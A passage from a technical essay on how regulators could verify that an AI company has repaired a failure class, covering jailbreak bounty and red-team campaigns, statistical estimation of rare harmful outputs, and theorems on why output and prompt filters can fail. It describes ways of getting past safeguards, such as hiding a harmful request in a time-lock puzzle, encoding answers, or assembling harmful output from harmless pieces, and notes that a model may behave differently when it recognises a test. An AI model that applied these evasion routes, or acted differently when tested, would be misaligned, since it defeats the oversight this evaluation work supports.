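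No bounty hunter got answers to all eight questions from the two-stage filter in 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure class was therefore still open, even though the bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the same experts attacked the final version.

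By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Both organisations were looking for universal jailbreaks, a more demanding target than a fix order usually requires. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by Davies, who leads UK AISI's work on jailbreaks, he contrasts a universal jailbreak with a one-off toxic answer. Somebody who wants to build a weapon needs many accurate answers, so OpenAI and Anthropic worry less about a single one. But a single sexualised image can harm the person in it. A model with no known universal jailbreak could still produce thousands of these images, and counting universal jailbreaks wouldn't reveal them.

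### What an unsuccessful campaign proves

The rule of three requires independent attempts, but in adaptive testing each attempt depends on the ones before. Testers therefore can't apply it to the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final version and conclude that a jailbreak for all eight questions turns up in less than 0.0015% of attempts. Kaur instead treats the whole campaign as the trial, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester, or a fresh run of the automated tool, and no shared information.

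The value of such a trial depends on two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the campaign finds a failure in a system that is really faulty, and *q*₀ the probability that it reports one in a system that is acceptable. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

and Kaur expresses the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is faulty:

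evidence = |log₂((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))|

With *q*₁ at 0.9 and *q*₀ at 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits. A regulator who started with even odds should now put the chance of a fault at 10%. One who started at 9 to 1 that the system was faulty should now be at even odds. A good campaign is an efficient test, since by Kaur's calculation a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

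If *q*₁ stays at 0.9 but *q*₀ is 0.85, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. That is about 0.6 bits, which lowers the regulator's probability of a fault only from 50% to 40%. Five unsuccessful campaigns of this kind give 2.92 bits in total, less than a single one of the better kind. (Kaur chose these values as illustrations and didn't measure them.) A report that gives only the testers' usual success rate, here 90% in both cases, doesn't show this difference.

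How often a campaign finds failures in an acceptable system depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means closed in the strict sense, a campaign can record a failure only if the grader makes a mistake, and *q*₀ is close to zero. But if the authority accepts one failure in 100,000 requests, even an unskilled automated campaign of 200,000 attempts has an 86% chance of finding at least one failure in a system that exactly meets this standard. In that case, the authority should count failures rather than test whether there are any.

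Testers have to get the value of *q*₁ by trying the same procedure on a positive control, a system known to have the failure. Without one, an authority can't tell whether a campaign found nothing because the system was sound or because the testers were ineffective. Kaur says that companies routinely build suitable systems, but almost none report how often their testers find the failure in them.

OpenAI has given UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed. Such a model is a useful control for checking that the forbidden output is possible and that the grader recognises it. But nearly anyone could get a forbidden answer from it, so success is not evidence that a tester can find a rare gap in a working safeguard. The same is true of Grok in early January 2026, when users needed no skill to make the images.

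A better control for a fix order would be the old system with only the reported prompts blocked, since that is the superficial repair the authority is worried about. The company could build it in a closed test environment, and the authority could randomly assign testers to this version or the real repair without telling them which they had. If testers break the superficial repair but not the real one, that is evidence that the two differ.

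Measuring *q*₁ precisely is expensive, though. If five independent teams attack the control and all succeed, the 95% lower bound on *q*₁ is only 55%, because a procedure that succeeds 55% of the time would succeed five times out of five about once in twenty tries. With a *q*₀ of 0.1, an unsuccessful campaign against the repaired system is then guaranteed to provide only about one bit, instead of 3.17. Showing with 95% confidence that *q*₁ is at least 0.9 takes 29 successes out of 29. Most authorities won't pay for 29 expert campaigns, so they will have to accept a rough figure or use automated tools that can start afresh cheaply.

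Independence is also hard to achieve. OpenAI describes outside testers who have built up their knowledge by working on many of its launches. That experience makes each of them better, but if they all learned the same methods, they will tend to miss the same failures. Kaur adds that a positive control overstates *q*₁ if the system under test recognises the test and behaves differently.

### Is effort a usable measure?

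In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They complained that people use the term for very different exercises and have no agreed standard for what testers do or report.

The complaint still applies to OpenAI's account of its private testers. Four organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated everything they found before the launch. The system card doesn't report how many hours they worked, how many jailbreaks they found, or any result from a positive control, so a reader can't calculate a likelihood ratio. The testing may have been excellent and the repairs real, but the account gives an outsider little evidence beyond the company's word.

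The same document also gives the best reason not to dismiss the practice. UK AISI found failures that OpenAI's own large automated effort had not prevented, and OpenAI published this. Those failures were real whether or not the method was standardised. But without standards, a campaign that finds nothing is weaker evidence, and an authority deciding whether to accept a repair will mostly see campaigns of that kind.

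Testers say they can measure how much effort it takes to break a system. UK AISI compared two systems released six months apart. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, so the two would have scored the same on a pass/fail test. But breaking the earlier system took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. This roughly fortyfold increase in time would stop many would-be attackers, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

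However, the figure applies only to the kind of request the testers tried. According to Davies, biological misuse took about five hours, while other harmful content took about 10 minutes. UK AISI also found that, even within one category, some systems answered certain forbidden requests directly, without any jailbreak. A company ordered to fix a problem with sexualised images therefore can't cite the hours testers spent on biological weapons.

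Hours of testing also aren't directly comparable between groups of testers. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, finding none in 1,736 hours implies, with 95% confidence, that bounty hunters would need at least 580 hours on average to find one. UK AISI's experts often needed only hours to find one against GPT-5.6. The two companies' safeguards differ, so this comparison can't show whose are stronger, but much of the gap could come from the testers' skill, tools and inside knowledge.

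The choice of measure can also change how strong a system looks. Anthropic's testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage filter at almost the same rate per attempt as in its predecessor, but in less time on average, so the newer filter looks weaker only when measured by time. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per attempt because time depends more on how much testing each system received. The average time also covers only successful testers. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours, and an authority that saw only the 30-hour figure would think the system much easier to break.

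Most of these problems have practical remedies. The authority can have comparable teams attack the control, which has only a superficial repair, and the system with the real repair. It can count all their hours, including the unsuccessful ones, and record the time to the first forbidden output rather than to a universal jailbreak. If the teams break the control in ten minutes but find nothing in 200 hours on the other system, the company has a good case that no one with similar skill and access will produce the failure easily. Each team should attack only one version, because what it learned from the first could help it break the second.

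The measure can't capture how quickly effort falls after the first success. UK AISI's 10-minute result was possible because someone else had already found and published the weakness. If one person spends 300 hours finding a way to make Grok undress people and then posts it, everyone who reads the post can do the same in minutes. An authority that accepts a repair on the basis of effort should therefore also ask how soon the company would notice such a post and how long it would need to respond.

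## Can rare failures be estimated before anyone sees them?

A test of 3,000 prompts would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten million requests, but a service that gets a million such requests a day would produce it about once every ten days. By the rule of three, testers would need to run about 30 million prompts without a failure to rule out this failure rate.

Testing each prompt once also can't distinguish a prompt that fails once in a thousand tries from one that fails once in a billion. Researchers have developed ways to tell such prompts apart, mostly by calculating the probability of a forbidden output instead of waiting for one to appear. So far they have tried these methods mainly on text models.

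### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how a model would behave on up to 90,000. The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the failure (*p(x)* in section 1). Much of the risk in use comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually include one with a higher probability than any in a smaller set.

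To forecast how much worse, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p(x)*)

which rises with *p(x)*. If the highest scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of three that the theory allows, then the share *S* of prompts that score above ψ satisfies

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

for large ψ. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The forecast for the worst of *n* prompts is the probability at which *S* equals 1/*n*.

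Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically fails once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 1.7% of the time, even if the testers have never seen a failure.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then measured how likely each of four Anthropic models was to answer with one particular harmful sentence. A program can calculate this from the model's output probabilities without generating any answers.

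When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the tests of the worst prompt, 72% were within that range. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts outside that range were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore usually accurate to within a factor of ten but sometimes badly wrong, and a tester can't tell from a single forecast whether it is one of the bad ones.

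Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, since they make a faulty system look safe. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the simpler method 72%. The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* answers fails when each prompt gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − *p(x₁)*) · (1 − *p(x₂)*) · … · (1 − *p(xₙ)*)

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even when no single prompt fails often. Estimates of this chance that started from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

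A model can give the same dangerous instructions in many wordings, so one particular sentence does not represent a failure class well. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword that indicated failure. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether that prompt would fail more than half the time. But this version needs a million or more answers, so it saves much less sampling.

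The forecasts in the experiments never went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only a little more extrapolation. That seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points, because any error in its slope makes the forecast less accurate the further the line is extended. In one of their applications, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate tended to grow the further ahead they went.

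After a repair, a company could still use this method by drawing 1,000 requests from its logs, measuring the probability of failure on each, and forecasting how high that probability will be for the worst request of the coming month. Testing the same 1,000 requests and seeing no failures would not provide that forecast. But the measurements have to be sensitive enough to detect very small probabilities. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a predictor fitted naively to about ten answers per prompt can mislead when failures are very rare.

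### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling measures a rare failure by making it common. Testers build a version of the model that fails often, collect its answers, and then correct for how much more likely that version was to write each one. With *k* answers *y₁* to *yₖ*, the estimated failure probability for a prompt is

(1/*k*) · Σ *h(yᵢ)* · *P(yᵢ)* / *U(yᵢ)*

Here *P(y)* is the probability that the real model writes the answer *y*, *U(y)* is the probability that the unsafe version writes it, and *h(y)* is 1 if the grader counts the answer as a failure and 0 otherwise.

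Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are failures, and the real model is five million times less likely to write each of those failures. The estimated failure rate is then 500/1,000 divided by five million, or one in ten million. Sampling directly from the real model would take ten million answers, on average, to produce one failure.

Angell and colleagues built their unsafe versions by shifting the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They tuned the shift to keep each unsafe version close to the original, because a very different model would fail in ways the original rarely does. On the 313 harmful requests described in section 1, their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

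They checked these estimates against 10,000 plainly sampled answers per request and left out the requests for which plain sampling found no failure. The comparison is therefore little evidence of the method's accuracy for failures much rarer than one in 10,000. Yet the method also produced far smaller estimates, including one of about one in 200 billion and the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4 in section 1. The high estimates are better supported, since plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced failures quickly.

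Very small estimates are hard to trust because the unsafe version may miss some of the ways the real model fails. Suppose the real model can fail in two ways, A once in 100 million answers and B once in ten million. The unsafe version produces A half the time but B only once in a million answers. In 1,000 answers, a tester will almost certainly see only A and get an estimate of one in 100 million, which is eleven times too low. In about one in a thousand such tests, B will turn up and raise the estimate to one in 10,000, which is about 900 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, even though each one is far from the true rate.

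Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to reduce this problem by retraining the model to make the event more likely, while penalising changes that concentrate on a few ways of producing it. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need examples of the failure to start. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 answers per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

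A factor of 16 is good for something that happens once in a billion tries. But the two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose probability they could verify, such as particular tokens appearing. Nobody can verify the rate of a very rare harmful answer in the same way. Yang and colleagues say that the answers observed in training can't be used to certify that the method has covered unobserved ones.

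Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the unsafe version altogether in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many answers from the real model in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure. They copy some of the answers that seem likely to fail, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, if 2 of 100 equally weighted answers seem likely to fail, the program might continue 50 copies of those two in total, each with a weight of 0.04%, and 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 1.96%. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

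The estimate is correct on average however the program groups the answers, though bad grouping makes it noisier. It also remains valid if the definition of the failure changes, because the program can regrade the same answers. Liu and colleagues point out that importance sampling may fail in that case, since the tester built the unsafe version around the old definition. Being able to regrade is useful for a fix order, because an authority and a company may still disagree about how to classify leotards when the test is over.

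All these methods hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random draws lead to a failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead look for rare prompts, using models that always choose the most probable token. They tested very small models on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search through prompts often found none that triggered the event, and so estimated its probability as exactly zero. An authority could easily mistake that estimate for proof that the class was closed.

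Methods that work on the model's internal activations avoid most of these zeros, but one of them tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. An authority most concerned about missed failures may prefer overestimates, but a company fined on the basis of one would have grounds to object.

### Adding up the harmful branches

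Every answer a language model can write is a path through a tree whose branches are possible next tokens, each with its own probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. In principle, a tester could grade every answer and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. But GPT-2 can write about 10⁴⁷ different answers of just ten tokens, which is far too many to grade.

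Nazeri and colleagues explore only part of the tree. If *p* is the true failure probability for the prompt and *P(y)* the probability of an answer *y*, then

Σ *P(y)* ≤ *p*, summed over the harmful answers found so far

because the unexplored part can only add to the total. The sum is therefore a sound lower bound, meaning one that is certain to lie at or below the true value. The method assumes that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. When the grader flags a beginning, the program can add the probability of that whole branch and move on.

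To find harmful branches quickly, the program extends partial answers that are fairly probable and whose internal representations resemble those of known harmful answers. Nobody has proved that this heuristic works well on every model. If it works badly, the program finds fewer harmful branches, and the lower bound it reports is less useful but still valid.

In one experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the program was limited to 1,000 tokens. At the usual sampling setting, it found a lower bound of four in ten million on the failure probability. Plain sampling with the same limit found no failures, which gave a 95% interval from zero to 5.2%. On Phi-4, with a different prompt, the lower bound was between two and three in 100 trillion, and the upper end of the plain sampling interval was 26% to 28%. Those upper ends are so high because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about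 a dozen complete answers, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage.

Any lower bound above zero on the probability of a harmful answer shows that the failure class isn't closed in the strict sense. This conclusion needs no confidence level, because the program lists the harmful answers and their probabilities, and anyone with access to the model can recompute them. The conclusion still depends on the grader, however. In several of the experiments, the grader counted any answer containing one of a few listed words, so the bound is rigorous for those words but only suggestive about harm.

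A small lower bound doesn't show that failures are rare. In the Llama experiment, the lower bound would have been correct whether the true probability was four in ten million or more than 100,000 times as high. The bound also rises as the search continues, so a company that wanted a low figure could stop early. At one setting the bound for Phi-4 was zero, which meant only that the program had found no harmful branch within its budget.

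These experiments also show that the strict form of "closed" can matter little in practice. If Phi-4's true probability of failure were as low as its lower bound, a service that received that prompt a million times a day would average less than one failure every 100,000 years. An authority probably wouldn't enforce an order over such a rare failure. But it would need an upper bound to know that the probability was so low, and this method doesn't provide one.

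Sampling settings also matter a great deal. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable tokens more strongly, reduced the Llama bound from four in ten million to about four in ten quintillion (10¹⁹). These are bounds rather than estimates, so the true probabilities may differ less. Still, a company should state the settings it tested, and an authority should check that the public gets the same ones.

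### Kinds of failure that nobody has recorded

All the methods so far require a definition of the failure. But whole kinds of failure may be missing from a complaint file. Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species their traps have missed.

The standard answer is the Good-Turing estimate. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If *n* is the number of records and *f₁* the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

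probability that the next record is of a new kind ≈ *f₁* / *n*

Suppose an authority has sorted 400 recorded failures into kinds, and 20 of those kinds appear only once. About 5% of further failures should then be of a kind that isn't in the file. This is because each of those 20 failures would have been a new kind if it had been recorded last, and together they make up 5% of the records.

This estimate gives a rough forecast of how many failures a repair will miss. The service in section 1 produced 20,000 forbidden outputs a day. If the company blocks every recorded kind completely and people keep asking for the same things, about 1,000 a day will remain. The company can't tell from the estimate what they look like or how many kinds there are.

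With 400 records, it is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate to analyse models' errors about arbitrary facts, gives a guarantee for it. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/*n* + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / *n*)

For 400 records and 95% confidence, the formula gives a maximum error of 26 percentage points, so with an estimate of 5%, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 31%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 257,000 records. The typical error is smaller than this worst case, but an authority shouldn't treat the 5% as exact.

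The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If the authority puts all sexualised images into one kind, no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero. If every wording of a request is a separate kind, nearly all of them appear once and the estimate is close to 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to text that models produce. Its automatic sorting counted paraphrases as separate kinds, which inflated the number of kinds seen once, so the paper treats its curves as upper bounds. The authority should define the kinds before anyone counts them, since a company would gain from broad ones.

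*STADS* (2018) brought the estimate into fuzzing, a way of testing programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. It uses the probability that the next input reveals any new behaviour as an upper bound on the probability that it reveals a new vulnerability. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) objects that such statistics don't work for vulnerabilities, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and because the results of fuzzing aren't independent.

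Both objections apply to complaints about a generative model. The estimate also assumes that the records are a random sample of failures, but complaints rarely cover pictures that users made privately. A random sample of flagged outputs from the company's logs would be better, though it would still exclude failures the grader can't recognise.

A related method puts an upper limit on how common an unrecorded kind of failure can be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that auditors will notice any new kind that appears at least ten times in a sample. Before the audit, the researchers set a maximum number of new kinds, *M*. They then find the prevalence at which a kind would have at most a 0.05/*M* chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With 100,000 sampled conversations and *M* = 10, for example, the limit is about 0.02%. If the auditors find no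 new kinds, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that any unrecorded kind is rarer than that.

On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a kind of harm just below this limit would still occur almost 20,000 times daily. The auditors are the weakest part, though. The formula doesn't account for their mistakes, so if they fail to recognise a kind of harm that appears thirty times, the calculation gives false assurance.

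Nobody seems to know how quickly the discovery of new error types slows as more cases are examined. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of types grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so that each tenfold increase in cases adds about the same number of new types. The main alternative it considers is a power law with an exponent of about 0.5, under which ten times as many cases would reveal roughly three times as many types. Under either rule, a longer search keeps finding new types. The paper calls its proposal a postulate and says that nobody has yet measured the discovery curve within one fixed use of a model.

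New kinds of failure can also appear because the product changes. After a year of red teaming, Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its list of the ways AI agents fail. Some of these failures may have existed all along, but the company also cites the rapid spread of new open-source agent software during that year. Good-Turing can estimate only what a larger sample of the same traffic would have contained. xAI could not have predicted from any sample of early December 2025 traffic how people would use the image-editing button it added later that month.

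### Access and attackers

| Method | What it gives | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | A forecast for the worst of many prompts | Output probabilities, or many answers per prompt |
| Importance sampling | An estimate for one prompt | The model's weights |
| Weighted ensemble | An estimate for one prompt | Control of the generation process and internal representations |
| Search of the output tree | A lower bound for one prompt | Token probabilities and internal representations |
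| Good-Turing | The share of further failures that will be of a new kind | A random sample of failures, sorted into kinds |

Someone testing through a public website can use few of these methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers one that needs no access to the model's internals, but its tests concern overlong and repetitive answers, which a program can easily recognise. Most of the other methods would require the company to run the calculation or let an outsider run it on the company's premises.

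Access doesn't solve the problem of people who choose their prompts deliberately, because extrapolation assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did use prompts meant to extract dangerous information, but a language model wrote them independently of one another, whereas real attackers learn from earlier attempts. If the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is a 1.7% failure rate, an attacker who finds such a prompt will probably succeed by sending it 60 times, and can then look for a better one.

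Importance sampling, weighted ensembles and the output tree each estimate risk for one prompt at a time, so a low estimate for one wording gives little assurance about another. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the riskiest of a large set of rewordings from a random 30% of them. But because the split was random, near copies ended up in both the 30% and the remainder, which is the problem described in section 5.

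Good-Turing has a similar limit. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says the estimate covers an attacker whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. An attacker with a better tool samples from a different distribution, where kinds of failure the tester never saw may be common.

Testers can search for failures deliberately, as in the campaigns of section 5. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in use and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Forecasts from logged requests suit ordinary users, whose requests next month will mostly resemble this month's. An adaptive campaign is a better test of what happens when people keep rewording a request until something works.

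## Can it be proved that no prompt produces the failure?

Every test in the earlier sections uses a set of requests, and a user can always write a request outside that set. A mathematical proof could cover requests that nobody has tried, so a company that had one wouldn't need to argue about how many prompts are enough.

### What a proof would have to cover

Let *F* be the set of outputs that the grader would count as failures. To prove the strict form of "closed", a company would have to show that no prompt can produce an output in *F*.

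The number of possible prompts is finite but far too large to check one by one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, so a proof has to be based on how the system works.

For an ordinary language model, a probability of exactly zero is out of reach. At each step, the model gives every token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

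probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*), summed over all tokens *j*

The exponential function is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. A text's probability is the product of these chances (section 6), so every text the model could write, including every forbidden one, has a probability above zero after every prompt. That probability can be extremely small. For example, a text of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

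Some systems draw only from the most probable tokens, which gives many texts a probability of zero. But a proof would have to show that this cut-off blocks every forbidden text after every prompt. Nazeri and colleagues still found harmful answers when they allowed only the ten most probable tokens at each step. In one experiment, an improbable token that led to harmful answers was consistently among those ten. Image generators that start from random noise don't multiply token probabilities, but nobody can list the pictures the noise might lead to, so it is no easier to prove that their probability of failure is zero.

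A provable claim about a model that samples its outputs therefore usually takes this form:

*P*(output in *F* | *x*) ≤ ε, for every prompt *x*

This bound limits the probability of failure on every possible prompt, including the worst one, whereas the bounds in section 3 limit only the average over some set of prompts. If ε is one in a billion, a user who found the worst prompt and sent it a million times would have at most a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure.

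### Behaviours that remain after training

Training usually makes a harmful behaviour rarer without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, examine whether this is enough when the user chooses the prompt. They describe a model as a mixture of two parts:

*P* = α · *P*₋ + (1 − α) · *P*₊

*P*₋ generates badly behaved text, *P*₊ generates well-behaved text, and α is the weight of *P*₋ before the user types anything. A prompt changes the weights as evidence changes odds. Text that is more likely under *P*₋ than under *P*₊ shifts weight towards *P*₋.

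The main assumption is that the two parts are distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence written by *P*₋ shifts the log odds towards it by more than β on average. The theorem then guarantees that some prompt of

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences makes the whole model behave about as badly as *P*₋. Here ε is the permitted difference, on a behaviour scale from −1 to 1.

The length of this prompt grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour much rarer lengthens it only a little. For two behaviours in Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues give possible values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. The bad part's weight, α, would then be between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. Making α another million times smaller would add at most three sentences.

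In an experiment on Llama 2, the researchers estimated that it would take about three sentences to change the model's behaviour, and it changed at roughly that length. An initial instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. But they couldn't extract *P*₋ from the model, so they used a separately trained model as a stand-in.

The theorem is a good reason not to accept training alone as proof that a class is closed. It doesn't show that a particular product will fail, because it covers a model without external filters and assumes that *P*₋ behaves badly on average after every prompt. The experiments tested general attitudes, such as agreeableness, that affect many sentences. A narrow class, such as one kind of forbidden picture, may not correspond to a part of the model with these properties. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that limiting prompt length could help in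 theory, but few useful products could set the limit below seven sentences.

### Filters based on meaning

A filter can discard a forbidden output no matter how likely the model was to produce it. But *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why a filter based on meaning can't always work.

For models that write computer programs, one obstacle is Rice's theorem, from 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave in a particular way. Suppose a filter could always detect whether a program will delete a user's files. Someone could give it a program that first runs a second, harmless program to the end and then deletes the files. The filter's output would show whether the second program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine that. Problems of this kind are called undecidable.

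Two recent papers extend this argument. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that no guardrail can block every program in a dangerous set defined by behaviour while allowing all others, and that no finite blacklist can block the whole set. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if the policy is undecidable, a filter that never lets a forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't show that any of these permitted outputs would be useful, however, and a company can still have a filter with no misses if it accepts enough wrongly blocked outputs.

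Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length. It is even less relevant to pictures, because there are finitely many possible pictures of a given size, so in principle a table could hold the correct verdict on each. The table would be impossibly large, and somebody would have to decide the verdicts, but neither problem makes the question undecidable.

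The second argument concerns encoded answers. If a model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, a harmless-looking text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that sees only the output has no information about which codes the user can reverse, so it must block everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this result doesn't cover filters that also see the prompt. The result also assumes that the encoded version counts as a failure. For pictures, the model would have to scramble an image precisely enough for the user to restore it, which would be hard for a system that only generates images.

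Finally, a user can combine harmless outputs into something harmful. For example, they can ask for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations, where each part has ordinary uses, and then assemble them. A filter that checks one output at a time never receives the complete program. In theory, even a system with only two permitted answers could reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time.

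The user has to know which parts to request and how to combine them, and someone who knows that much may have little need for the model. The argument's effect on a fix order also depends on how the order is worded. If a user combines two permitted pictures in an editing program, the generator hasn't produced a forbidden picture. An order that covers only the generator's output could therefore be fully obeyed while people still used the generator to help make such pictures.

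### Filters with limited computing time

Companies want filters that use less computation than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this limit can make a prompt filter impossible. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computation to open.

One such puzzle requires computing

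*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number *t* times in a row, and using more computers doesn't speed this up. In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides it in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the request. A much faster filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

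The theorem assumes that the puzzles are secure and that the filter is significantly faster than the model. It proves only that some models can't be protected by such a filter, and the model in the proof searches for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Their warning is fair, but it isn't evidence that any image generator has this weakness.

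Ball and colleagues also prove that for any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm such that no efficient output filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the proof constructs the definition of harm, and Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the proof keeps the test for harm separate from the filter because a test that the filter could compute would itself be a filter.

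People can usually recognise nudity at a glance, so this theorem is no reason to expect a nudity filter to fail. But a picture doesn't show consent, so no amount of computing time would let a filter detect it from the picture.

In Amsterdam, the companies argued that guaranteeing 100% compliance was technically impossible. The theorems give this only limited support, because none of them rules out an image service that blocks every sexualised picture of a real person by also blocking many harmless pictures.

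### A guarantee that holds for every prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) aim to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject, such as medicine. They prove an upper bound that holds for every prompt, but they accept some wrong refusals to get it.

The method, called VALID, uses two models. A capable model *L* sees the prompt *x* and proposes an answer *y*. A small guide model *G*, trained only on text about the permitted subject, computes how likely it would be to write *y* without seeing the prompt. If *y* has *N* tokens, the system accepts it when

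log₂(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *k* · *N*

Otherwise it samples another answer from *L*, and after *T* rejections it returns no answer. The setting *k* limits how much more likely *L* may be than *G* to generate each token, on average.

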